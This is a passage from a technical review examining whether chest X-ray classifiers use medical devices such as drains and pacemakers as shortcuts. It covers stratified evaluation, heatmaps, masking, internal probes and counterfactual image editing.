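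The drain labels are a weak point, because those for images without pneumothorax come from a detector that Sourget and colleagues trained only on pneumothorax images. Pedersen and colleagues, who reused the labels for their MedCLIP probes, report labelled drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 test images with pneumothorax and in 10,494 (46%) of the 22,931 without. The 46% seems too high, since 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without pneumothorax had a drain in a hand-labelled CheXpert sample. The hospitals differ, but a detector trained this way may well label other tubes as drains.

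With labels like these, overall AUROC is also a poor check on whether a model relies on devices. If 63% of sick and 46% of healthy patients had a device, the hypothetical model's overall AUROC would be 0.76, the same as within each group, even though it would rely on devices as heavily as before. Pedersen and colleagues' overall AUROC (0.839) is close to their within-group figures, but this is therefore weak evidence that their model doesn't rely on drains.

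One commercial product, by contrast, detected pneumothoraces about as often without a chest tube as with one. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on supine radiographs from the emergency department and intensive care unit of a Tokyo hospital, with CT as the reference. They counted each side of the chest separately and excluded any side where a doctor had inserted a chest tube after the radiograph but before the CT scan. The software found 76 of 114 pneumothoraces. Chest tubes were present in 45% of those it found and 42% of those it missed (p = 0.89).

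Grouping these counts by tube status gives a sensitivity of 68% (34/50) with a tube and 66% (42/64) without. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −15 to +20, so a gap of the size seen in some research models is still possible. The real interval is probably somewhat wider, because some patients contributed more than one pneumothorax. Endotracheal tubes were present in 38% of detected and 29% of missed cases, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.82).

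Nakamura and colleagues did not report specificity by tube status, which would show whether a tube raises the score of a patient without pneumothorax. They attributed 2 of the software's 19 false alarms to external medical devices and 10 to skin folds.

### Effusion, cardiomegaly, edema, pneumonia and atelectasis

For effusion, the clearest stratified result is the 17.5-point difference in sensitivity that Fathi and colleagues found on their deliberately skewed subset of CheXpert. Evidence from less artificial data is indirect.

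In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) examined ten high-ranking models from the CheXpert competition, using 700 studies that radiologists had labelled from the images. For each model and finding, they fitted a logistic regression to see which other observations predicted a wrong classification. Support devices were a significant predictor for effusion in four models, for cardiomegaly in three, and for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia) in two. They list no significant result for edema or for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

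With fifty regressions and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three significant results for devices, so nine is more than expected. But ten models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, so the nine results are far from independent. When the results were averaged over the models, the intervals were too wide to tell whether devices made errors more or less likely.

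Even if classifiers clearly did worse on one group, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that relies on devices misses fewer sick patients but raises more false alarms when a device is present. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the hypothetical model is wrong for 19% of patients with a device and 13% of those without. Judged by error rate alone, it does better on patients without devices, but it misses 69% of the sick patients in that group.

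In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) report sensitivity and specificity for lung opacities by device. They tested an in-house research system at two fixed thresholds on 375 patients at one hospital, with labels based mainly on CT. Thirty-seven patients had a visible device, most often a pacemaker (17) or a central venous catheter (9).

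| Opacities | With a device | Without a device |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lower threshold | 17/17, 100% (82–100) | 118/122, 97% (92–99) |
| Sensitivity, higher threshold | 16/17, 94% (73–99) | 113/122, 93% (87–96) |
| Specificity, lower threshold | 2/20, 10% (3–30) | 90/216, 42% (35–48) |
| Specificity, higher threshold | 9/20, 45% (26–66) | 120/216, 56% (49–62) |

The counts are derived from percentages published by Tomiyama and colleagues, and the 95% Wilson intervals in brackets are calculated from those counts. At the lower threshold, the system gave positive results for 18 of the 20 patients who had devices but no opacities, as a model that treats devices as evidence would. However, the six radiologists who read the same images without assistance also had lower specificity when a device was visible (45% against 56% in one of the two sessions), so some of the difference probably comes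 from the patients. Sensitivity was too close to 100% in both groups to reveal a gap. Only 38 of the 139 opacities were consolidations, so these results are weak evidence about pneumonia. The main text gives no device comparison for effusion, although 119 patients had an effusion.

Most validations of commercial products contain no device comparison. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria. Sensitivity was 84% for effusion (95% interval 79 to 89, 197 patients), 77% for consolidation and other opacities (71 to 83, 172 patients), 74% for edema (59 to 85, 42 patients) and 64% for atelectasis (56 to 72, 143 patients). The main text does not report any of these figures separately for patients with and without devices. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no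 outputs, so they could not calculate an AUROC and could have compared the two groups only at the manufacturer's threshold.

In their sample, if half of the 42 edema patients had a device, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between patients with and without devices would extend about 27 percentage points either way. For the 197 effusion cases, it would extend about 10 points. A validation study of ordinary size could therefore detect a large difference for effusion but would probably miss one for edema.

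For cardiomegaly, the closest thing to direct evidence outside specially built datasets comes from Chen and colleagues' analysis of three models, which found a link between devices and errors of either kind. For edema and pneumonia, there appear to be no published figures for sensitivity or AUROC with and without devices, though existing data could provide rough ones. Sourget and colleagues tested their six models on effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumonia and atelectasis in MIMIC-CXR, which has a combined device label, but they broke down those results only by age, sex and race.

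### How slice discovery linked shortcuts to sex gaps

Stratified evaluation requires the tester to know which device to look for. Slice discovery instead groups similar images and finds the groups on which the model performs unusually well or badly. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues, in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied this method to networks trained on CheXpert and on the NIH images. They used an extra trained layer to reduce the network's internal representation of each image to 128 numbers, then clustered images with the finding separately from those without it. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label of 0 or 1.

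Earlier research had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues suspected that drains caused the difference. In their CheXpert sample of 972 hand-labelled images, about half of both the men and the women with pneumothorax had a drain, but among patients without pneumothorax, drains were more common in men (23.0% against 14.7%). A classifier that relies on drains would therefore raise more false alarms on men. Applied to these patients, the hypothetical model would have an AUROC of 0.79 for men and 0.82 for women, although it detects the disease itself equally well in both. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found generally higher AUROCs for women.

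To test the idea, Olesen and colleagues compared AUROC by sex on CheXpert over ten random train-test splits. AUROC differed significantly between men and women with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when the test set had equal drain rates in both sexes (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap. However, a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the gap vanished, and the clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had.

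For atelectasis, the suspected shortcut was a treatment marker, ECG cables. Olesen and colleagues, who are not radiologists, looked at 100 random images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst cluster and 10% of the best. Among images with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. A network that used cables to predict atelectasis would produce this pattern.

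The atelectasis result is weaker evidence than the pneumothorax result. The clusters are extreme cases, so they don't show how much cables affect performance on a typical patient, and images with cables may share other features, such as a bedside view. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables also explain the sex gap in atelectasis classifiers, but they don't report how many men and women had cables, or any test in which the rates were equal.

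### Why a gap is not proof

Patients usually get a device because their disease is serious, and serious disease is easier to see. In *Deep Learning to Quantify Pulmonary Edema in Chest Radiographs* (2020), one of the two models separated the most severe grade of edema from no edema with an AUROC of 0.99, the middle grade with 0.88 and the mildest with 0.79. Suppose that 60% of edema patients with devices are in the most severe grade, 30% in the middle and 10% in the mildest, and that the proportions are reversed for patients without devices. Against the same healthy patients, the AUROC would be 0.94 with devices and 0.84 without, even if the model ignored devices.

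Effusion probably behaves similarly. In Tomiyama and colleagues' study, unassisted radiologists found about 74% of small effusions and 97% of moderate ones.

The views taken also differ between the groups. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, having a lateral view greatly reduced edema errors for two of the ten models, with odds ratios of about 0.06. Patients who are well enough to stand for a lateral view probably have fewer devices, so comparing patients with and without devices could also measure the effect of the extra image. Coexisting pneumothorax also predicted errors on effusion in five models, and coexisting edema more than doubled the odds of an error on cardiomegaly in two. The total number of coexisting diseases did not predict errors for any model or finding.

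Some of these differences can hide a device effect. A working drain shrinks the pneumothorax, and the software that Nakamura and colleagues tested detected 97% of pneumothoraces wider than 35 mm on CT (95% interval 84 to 99.6) but 45% of smaller ones (33 to 57). If the drained pneumothoraces were smaller, the software could have benefited from the tube and still had the same sensitivity in both groups. Nakamura and colleagues did not compare drained and undrained pneumothoraces of equal size. Devices can also obscure the finding, as *PCXR-Copilot* notes for edema.

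### Matching on severity and view

A tester can remove part of the problem by matching each sick patient who has a device with one who doesn't but whose disease is of similar size and whose radiograph has the same view. The tester then compares sensitivity only within these pairs. In the edema example, comparing patients of the same grade would eliminate the false gap. The same approach works for healthy patients, matched on view and coexisting findings.

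*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* comes close to this for pneumothorax, reporting how CheXNet, a research network, performed on supine radiographs grouped by pneumothorax size. In patients without a chest tube, CheXNet performed poorly at every size, and its performance rose notably as the share of patients with tubes increased. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because CheXNet did poorly even on large pneumothoraces without a tube.

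Networks can detect undrained pneumothorax on supine films. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded every image with a drain and still reported AUROCs above 0.94. An earlier model by other researchers reached 0.92, with drains visible in about half of its pneumothorax images. The two figures come from different patients, so they don't show that leaving out drains improves a model.

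Matching only partly solves the problem. Suitable matches are scarce when nearly every patient in intensive care has a device, and patients matched on a grade such as "small" or "large" can still differ within that grade. They can also differ in clinical history, where words such as "thoracentesis" (removing pleural fluid with a needle) and "tube" can predict effusion, according to *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025). Even with matching, comparing AUROC within each device group would miss the kind of reliance in the hypothetical model.

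False alarms are therefore worth checking separately, since severity cannot explain them. If patients with a device but without the finding get more false alarms than patients with neither, matched on view and coexisting findings, the device becomes a much more likely cause. The studies above that report specificity or scores for patients with a device but without the finding did not match them this way.

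## What do heatmaps, masking and internal probes show about device use?

Comparing patients with and without devices cannot fully separate the effect of the device from that of severity or view, so researchers have also examined the classifiers themselves. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that influence a score. In masking, researchers cover part of the image and measure the change in score, and they use probes to read information from a network's internal layers. These tests show that networks represent devices in some detail and can classify radiographs with the lungs blanked out. They show much less about what share of a score comes from a device, and none measures this for edema.

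### Why a highlighted tube does not show how much the tube matters

Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, is easiest to follow in a network whose last convolutional layer divides the image into a coarse grid and computes a set of features for each cell. The network averages each feature over the grid and adds up the weighted averages to get its score for a finding. Grad-CAM applies the same weights to each cell separately, which gives that cell's contribution:

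$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v), \qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=z_c-b_c$$

Here $A_k(u,v)$ is feature $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, $w_{kc}$ is its weight for finding $c$, and $HW$ is the number of cells. $z_c$ is the score before conversion to a probability, and $b_c$ is a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map only rearranges evidence already in the score. The usual display also sets negative cells to zero and rescales the rest, so the brightest cell looks the same whatever its value.

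Suppose a drain crosses 4 cells of a 10-by-10 grid, each with a value of 20, and the other 96 cells each have a value of 2.5. The drain cells are eight times brighter than the rest but supply only a quarter of the evidence (80 of 320 units). They add 0.8 to the score, which would raise a probability of 50% to 69%. If every value were a tenth as large, the heatmap would look identical, but the drain cells would add only 0.08 and raise the same probability to 52%.

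Even the 0.8 combines the effect of the drain with that of its surroundings. On a 320-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels that also contain lung and pleura, and its features depend on an even wider area. A pneumothorax drain ends in the same space as the air it removes, so the bright cells may reflect the air.

SHAP, another method, divides the image into patches, covers many combinations of them, and gives each patch a share of the resulting change in score. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network trained on PadChest. The area around the pacemaker raised the cardiomegaly score in one image, while the heart raised it in an image without a pacemaker. This is direct evidence about pacemakers and cardiomegaly, but it comes only from illustrative images, and Sourget and colleagues did not report how often this happened or how many cardiomegaly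 predictions depended on it.

### Whether heatmaps reveal known shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts so that they knew what a heatmap should highlight. Their data included hand radiographs for estimating bone age, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if every signal switched less than 10%.

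The four heatmap methods the researchers tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. On images without the planted signal, the heatmaps did not reliably distinguish the networks that relied on it from the normal ones. They also sometimes highlighted a signal in networks that did not use it.

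A chest drain is close to the easiest case for heatmaps, since it is visible and testers already suspect it. They can choose images that contain a drain and make heatmaps for the pneumothorax score. But they still need to rule out a false alarm, for example by making heatmaps of the same images with a network trained on data where drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. If the drain is just as bright in both sets, the heatmaps are not evidence that the classifier relies on it.

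Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only a concept-based method helped, and only for visible signals. That method measures how strongly a score responds to a concept the user has defined in advance. The study did not test radiologists reading radiographs, but a 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, similarly describes detecting shortcuts from standard explanation tools alone as challenging.

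Chapagai and colleagues tested heatmaps on real radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on NIH images. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings in the Stanford images. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline for 88.8%.

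They then tested whether a plausible heatmap meant that a positive result was correct. For each map, they divided the share of highlighting inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. For the convolutional network, this ratio separated true from false positives with an AUROC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The distance between the model's score and its threshold did better at all three sites, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

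Chapagai and colleagues did not record devices, so their study can't be used to tell how often devices caused the false positives. It does show a weakness in the usual reassurance that a heatmap is "on the chest", since drains, central lines and pacemaker leads are on the chest too. A tester with device outlines could calculate the same ratio for the device, although the coarse grid would blur a thin tube. The result would still describe where the evidence lies rather than how much it adds.

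### Covering the device

Masking directly measures how the classifier's score changes when the drain is covered. If the score falls, something in the covered area probably contributed to it, but that could be the drain, lung or pleural air.

The patch itself can also change the score. An ordinary classifier has never been trained on radiographs with a blank rectangle over the ribs, and it may respond to the rectangle's edges or to the missing texture. The tester therefore needs a control patch of the same size and shape over similar anatomy elsewhere in the image.

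Suppose covering a drain lowers the score from 2.0 to 0.8, a drop of 1.2, and covering the matching area on the other side of the chest lowers it from 2.0 to 1.3, a drop of 0.7. Only the difference of 0.5 is specific to the drain's location. Without the second test as a control, the tester would estimate the effect at 1.2, more than twice as much.

The 0.5 could still include the effect of a pneumothorax under the first patch, since the other side may be healthy. Repeating the test on patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax helps, because the disease could not then explain a larger drop at the drain than at the control patch. Image generators can fill the hole with realistic tissue instead of leaving a blank patch, but they may alter other features.

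### Classifying radiographs without the lungs

*Mask of truth* covers the lungs instead of the devices. Sourget and colleagues used 93,203 frontal PadChest images with automatically generated lung outlines and trained networks to detect five findings: cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and effusion. They made five versions of the dataset:

- the full images
- everything except the lungs, cut out along their outline
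- everything except a rectangle around the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only a rectangle around the lungs

They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version, with five-fold cross-validation, and tested each model on all five versions. When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, it was still at least 0.74 with the whole rectangle removed, including the heart as well as the lungs.

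Some of this performance could come from patient characteristics. A logistic regression given only birth year, sex and view reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, and a network could estimate age, sex or view from what remains of an image. The networks scored higher than these baselines, so they also had other information. It could have come from devices such as pacemaker generators, ECG leads and tubes in the neck, which can remain visible when the lungs are masked, or from text and image borders. Sourget and colleagues did not test which of these the networks used.

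Masking the lungs also leaves some evidence of disease, especially of effusion and pneumothorax, which occur in the pleural space rather than the lung. Chapagai and colleagues extended their chest region because effusion and basal atelectasis lie in recesses that a plain outline of the lungs and heart would cut across. Cardiomegaly is even easier to detect without the lungs, because removing them along their outline leaves the heart in place.

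More surprisingly, the networks trained on full images did better for all five findings on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near or below chance. The lung-only images also differed most from the images the networks were trained on, so these results may not mean that the lungs were almost useless to them. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's internal representation of each masked image with that of the original, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.76 for lung-only images and 0.90 for images without lungs. When they kept a rectangle around the lungs instead, the similarity rose to 0.89 and performance improved considerably.

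The lower similarity may partly reflect how much of the original image was missing, so it does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the drop. The study's experiments on retinal photographs show more clearly that masks can affect results. When the researchers enlarged the mask for only one class, a glaucoma classifier trained on images of just the optic disc reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, because mask size alone separated the classes. A device test could have the same problem if the patches are larger in sick patients.

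Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on full images from the NIH. The table gives AUROCs for two of the five versions, next to the baseline from PadChest.

| Finding | Birth year, sex and view only (PadChest) | Trained without lungs (NIH) | Trained on full images (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
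| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The networks trained without lungs did little better than chance on most findings, as expected if they had learned cues specific to PadChest. However, they had never been trained on unmasked images, so the test images differed from their training images in masking as well as in hospital. The full-image networks, which had been trained on unmasked images, also did poorly.

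### The comparison with a radiologist

To test whether a doctor could find useful evidence in the remaining areas, Sourget and colleagues showed 75 images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. For each combination of finding and masking, they included one image with a high model score, one with a score near the median and one with a low score. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five findings, because a patient could have several. The resident found 2 of them, both in images with the lungs removed along their outline. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

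This suggests that the networks used information that radiologists do not normally use, but the comparison is uneven. The networks had trained on tens of thousands of masked images, while the resident had seen ten practice images. The resident also had to decide which findings were present, whereas AUROC measures only how well a model ranks images. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. The resident had difficulty with full images too, partly because nobody had told him which view each one showed. Because the study tested only one reader, it cannot show how much another radiologist would have found.

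### What the MedCLIP probes measured

A probe is a small classifier trained on the output of one layer of a network whose weights stay fixed. If the probe can predict whether a device is present, the layer encodes the device. Pedersen and colleagues instead trained probes to predict pneumothorax and compared the results for patients with and without drains at each probed layer.

Seventeen linear probes were attached to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on radiographs and medical text. Sixteen took the outputs of successive blocks as input, and one took the final averaged output. The final probe had the AUROCs reported earlier, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Each probe's confidence was measured as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

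Average confidence was low and similar in all four groups through the first 13 blocks, then diverged. It rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax. For patients without pneumothorax, it stayed below 0.25 but was higher in those with a drain than in those without one. An earlier study by another group had planted artificial shortcuts and found that localised ones, such as a red square, affected confidence in late layers, while noise spread across the image affected it in early layers. Pedersen and colleagues therefore interpret the late divergence as a sign of reliance on drains.

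The pattern fits that interpretation but does not establish it. Patients with and without pneumothorax also diverge in the late layers, so the change may mark the depth at which the disease becomes readable. The confidence measure is also ambiguous, because distance from 0.5 does not show whether the prediction was positive or negative. Higher confidence in patients with a drain but no pneumothorax could mean more confident false alarms or more confident correct negatives. Average predicted probabilities would distinguish the two.

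The drain labels add further uncertainty. Pedersen and colleagues describe inspecting five images. Three had the automatic label "no drain" although a small drain was visible, and the other two were a uniformly grey image and a skull X-ray. They present all five as standout examples rather than a random sample, so these images can't be used to estimate the error rate.

The study also probed cardiomegaly on PadChest, with an AUROC of 0.905, but it compared X-ray machines rather than patients with and without pacemakers. The MedCLIP evidence on support devices is therefore limited to drains and pneumothorax.

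### Encoding a device and using it

Even a perfect device probe would show only that the information is available. Suppose an internal layer produces a vector $z$, and the final step of the classifier computes its score as

$$s(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

If a device shifts $z$ by an amount $a$ along a direction $v$, the score changes by $a\,(w\cdot v)$. A probe that reads $z$ along $v$ can detect the device whatever the value of $w$, even if $w\cdot v$ is zero and the device has no effect on the score. The hypothetical classifier used earlier to explain stratified evaluation gave a device a weight of 1.5. If that weight were zero and the internal layer were unchanged, a device probe would be just as accurate.

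Radiology reports describe devices, so networks trained on them can be expected to encode devices. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists separate features for pacemakers, endotracheal tube position and the removal of chest tubes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each of a model's internal vectors from a few features in a large learned set. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often work out what each one represents. The list shows that the model encodes these devices, but not that its statements about disease depend on them.

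Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts in a pneumothorax classifier. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on the output of RAD-DINO, a radiograph encoder. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with pneumothorax from those without, then had a language model score each from 0 to 10 for whether it marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Twenty-four scored at least 8. A broader prompt, covering any cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax, gave 38 features, including ones for ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

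A fifth of the selected features marked tubes, but this fraction is not a reliable estimate of how common such features are in ordinary classifiers. The training set had 576 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so any feature that detected drains would also separate the two classes. The drain labels came from the CheXpert split published by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues.

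Fel and colleagues checked the tube features against a direction calculated from drain labels, using 600 images balanced for drains and pneumothorax. Directions derived from the tube features captured 98% of the length of the labelled direction, compared with about 10% expected from eight random directions in the encoder's 768-dimensional space. The language model had therefore identified drain-related features without being given drain labels, although the researchers had used the labels to balance the images.

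The classifier's errors were evidence that it used drains to predict pneumothorax. Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax being present or absent. Its accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same type of classifier trained on balanced data. Both classifiers had the same encoder, so the difference came from how they used its output.

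These estimates are imprecise: in a group of 25 patients, an accuracy of 56% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 73%. Even the balanced classifier was close to chance in its worst group. The perfect link between drains and pneumothorax makes a classifier far more likely to rely on drains than it would be with an ordinary hospital dataset, where many patients have only one of the two.

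## Does the prediction change when a device is edited into or out of the image?

Researchers can generate a counterfactual image, an edited radiograph in which one feature, such as a pacemaker, is added or removed and the rest is meant to stay the same. They then compare the classifier's scores on the original and edited versions, which is an alternative to covering the device with a blank patch. The published tests show that classifiers trained on strongly skewed data respond to pacemakers and drains. They also show that the editing itself can change a score, and that image generators, like classifiers, learn to associate devices with diseases.

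### What the test tries to measure

Suppose $x_1$ is a patient's radiograph with a device and $x_0$ is the radiograph the same patient would have had at the same moment without it. The effect of the device on a classifier's score $f$ is

$$\Delta = f(x_1) - f(x_0)$$

The hypothetical classifier used earlier to explain stratified evaluation gave a device a weight of 1.5, so its $\Delta$ is 1.5 for every patient, sick or healthy.

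Only one of the two images exists. Radiographs from before and after an operation are a poor substitute, because the disease and the patient's position can change in between, and a drain removes the very air or fluid that the classifier should detect. The tester therefore generates an approximation, $\hat{x}_0$, and measures

$$f(x_1) - f(\hat{x}_0) = \Delta + e, \qquad e = f(x_0) - f(\hat{x}_0)$$

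The error $e$ comes from everything else the edit changed. If it is positive for some images and negative for others, it mostly cancels in an average over many patients. But if removing pacemakers also tends to shrink the heart, $e$ is positive on average, and the tester will mistake the effect of a smaller heart for that of the device.

### How diffusion editing works

Most recent editors use diffusion models. To train one, researchers add random noise to real radiographs and teach a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then turn noise into a realistic image by removing a little of it at a time. To remove a pacemaker from an existing radiograph, the editor goes through these steps:

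1. It adds enough noise to blur the details while keeping the general anatomy.
2. It uses the predicted noise to estimate what the clean image would look like.
3. It passes that estimate to a device classifier and calculates which pixel changes would lower the probability of a pacemaker.
4. It removes some noise, applies a small push in that direction and another towards the original image, and returns to step 2.

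The second step follows from the way the noise was added. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at step $t$, the noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Replacing $\epsilon$ with the network's prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives the estimate

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

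*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes an image editor called FastDiME, which skips the complete second round of denoising that its predecessor, DiME, ran at every step to get a clean image. This cut the time to edit 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

FastDiME also limits where the image can change, without requiring anyone to outline the device by hand. Halfway through the process, it starts comparing the estimated clean image with the original, marking the regions that differ most, and restoring everything outside them.

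An older alternative is inpainting, which fills a masked region with plausible content. One earlier editing method used inpainting as a separate final step, without guidance from the classifier, so the removed feature could come back. The inpainted anatomy may also differ from what was behind the device. When a drain crosses a pneumothorax, the generator may or may not continue the air underneath, which can change the pneumothorax score.

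### Pacemakers and cardiomegaly

Weng and colleagues trained networks to detect cardiomegaly on three sets of CheXpert images, with pacemakers in 100%, 75% and 50% of the images with cardiomegaly. The 50% set was balanced, so a pacemaker carried no information about cardiomegaly. They tested each network on images with the same mix as its training data and on a balanced test set. Then they used FastDiME to edit every image in the balanced test set, removing the pacemaker if there was one and adding one if there was not. They repeated the experiment with drains and pneumothorax on the NIH images.

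| Finding and device | Positives with device | AUROC, matching test | AUROC, balanced test | Average absolute change | Average fall on removal | Average rise on addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
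| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The last three columns are changes in predicted probability. The network trained with a pacemaker in every positive image relied on the pacemaker. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of cardiomegaly by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. The network's AUROC fell from 0.98 on matching images to 0.58 on balanced ones. That drop alone could have come from another feature that accompanies pacemakers, such as printed text, but the edits suggest that the pacemaker itself was responsible, as long as they changed little else.

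The balanced network's scores still changed by 0.12 on average when the pacemaker was added or removed, almost as much as the 75% network's 0.15. But the signed averages were close to zero, so the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. The network might respond to pacemakers differently in different patients. A simpler explanation is that part of the change comes from the editing, which alters the pixels around the device and moves scores in either direction.

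Subtracting 0.12 from 0.15 would not isolate the pacemaker's effect, because average absolute changes don't simply add. Suppose editing alone causes normally distributed changes with a mean of zero and an average absolute size of 0.12. A real device effect of 0.10 would then raise the average absolute change only to about 0.15. The signed averages are more informative. The 75% network's prediction fell by an average of 0.14 when the pacemaker was removed and rose by an average of 0.03 when it was added.

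Those two numbers should be similar if the network responds to the device in the same way in both groups and the edits work equally well. The difference may mean that the added pacemakers were less convincing than real ones. The AUROC of the most skewed network also rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on the flipped images, as it might if the edited images contained weaker device signals. Perfect edits should hardly affect the AUROC, because flipping every device in a balanced set leaves the set balanced.

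Drains showed the reverse pattern, with predictions changing little when a drain was removed and more when one was added. The average change for the most skewed network was 0.13, which is small given that its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65. A likely reason is that the editor alters drains less effectively than pacemakers. In a separate evaluation of the editor, the device classifier's output changed by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. If a drain is still partly visible after the edit, the test will underestimate how much the network relies on it. The pacemaker and drain figures therefore can't be fairly compared to judge how strongly networks use each device.

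This is direct evidence that the classifiers relied on pacemakers to predict cardiomegaly and on drains to predict pneumothorax, but their training data were deliberately skewed. Weng and colleagues did not report the same test on a network trained on CheXpert's natural mix of patients, so the results show how reliance grows with skew but not how large it is in an ordinary classifier.

### Editing at higher resolution

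FastDiME edited radiographs of 224 by 224 pixels, in which a pacemaker lead can be very thin. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edited 512-by-512 images. It compressed each image to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers per position, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and converted the result back to pixels. On skin images of the same size, MedDiME was about 4 times faster than FastDiME and used about a thirteenth of its peak memory.

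MedDiME also chooses the editable region differently from FastDiME, which uses the places where the image has already changed. MedDiME uses the positions to which the device classifier is most sensitive. For CheXpert, it selects the top 30% of positions at each step and then expands the region slightly. That area is large for a pacemaker and could include part of the heart.

Zeng and colleagues tested only the removal of pacemakers, because current diffusion models have difficulty drawing such detailed objects realistically. That difficulty supports the suspicion that FastDiME's added pacemakers were weaker than its removals. On radiographs, they measured only the quality of these edits. They did not test a classifier for cardiomegaly or any other chest finding, so their results do not add evidence that such classifiers rely on pacemakers.

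### Removing the disease and keeping the device

A tester can also remove the disease and leave the device. If a classifier still reports a pneumothorax after the editor has removed the air and left the drain, something else is producing the positive result. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) built such a test from CANDID-PTX, a dataset with outlines of both pneumothoraces and drains. Only 1% of its images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set had just 16 such images, too few for a precise estimate.

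They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 radiographs with text descriptions. To edit an image, they gave the model the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" and two masks. The edit mask covered the pneumothorax, and the prompt applied only there. The keep mask covered the drain, and the editor restored that region after every denoising step. The rest of the image could change slightly to avoid a visible seam around the edit.

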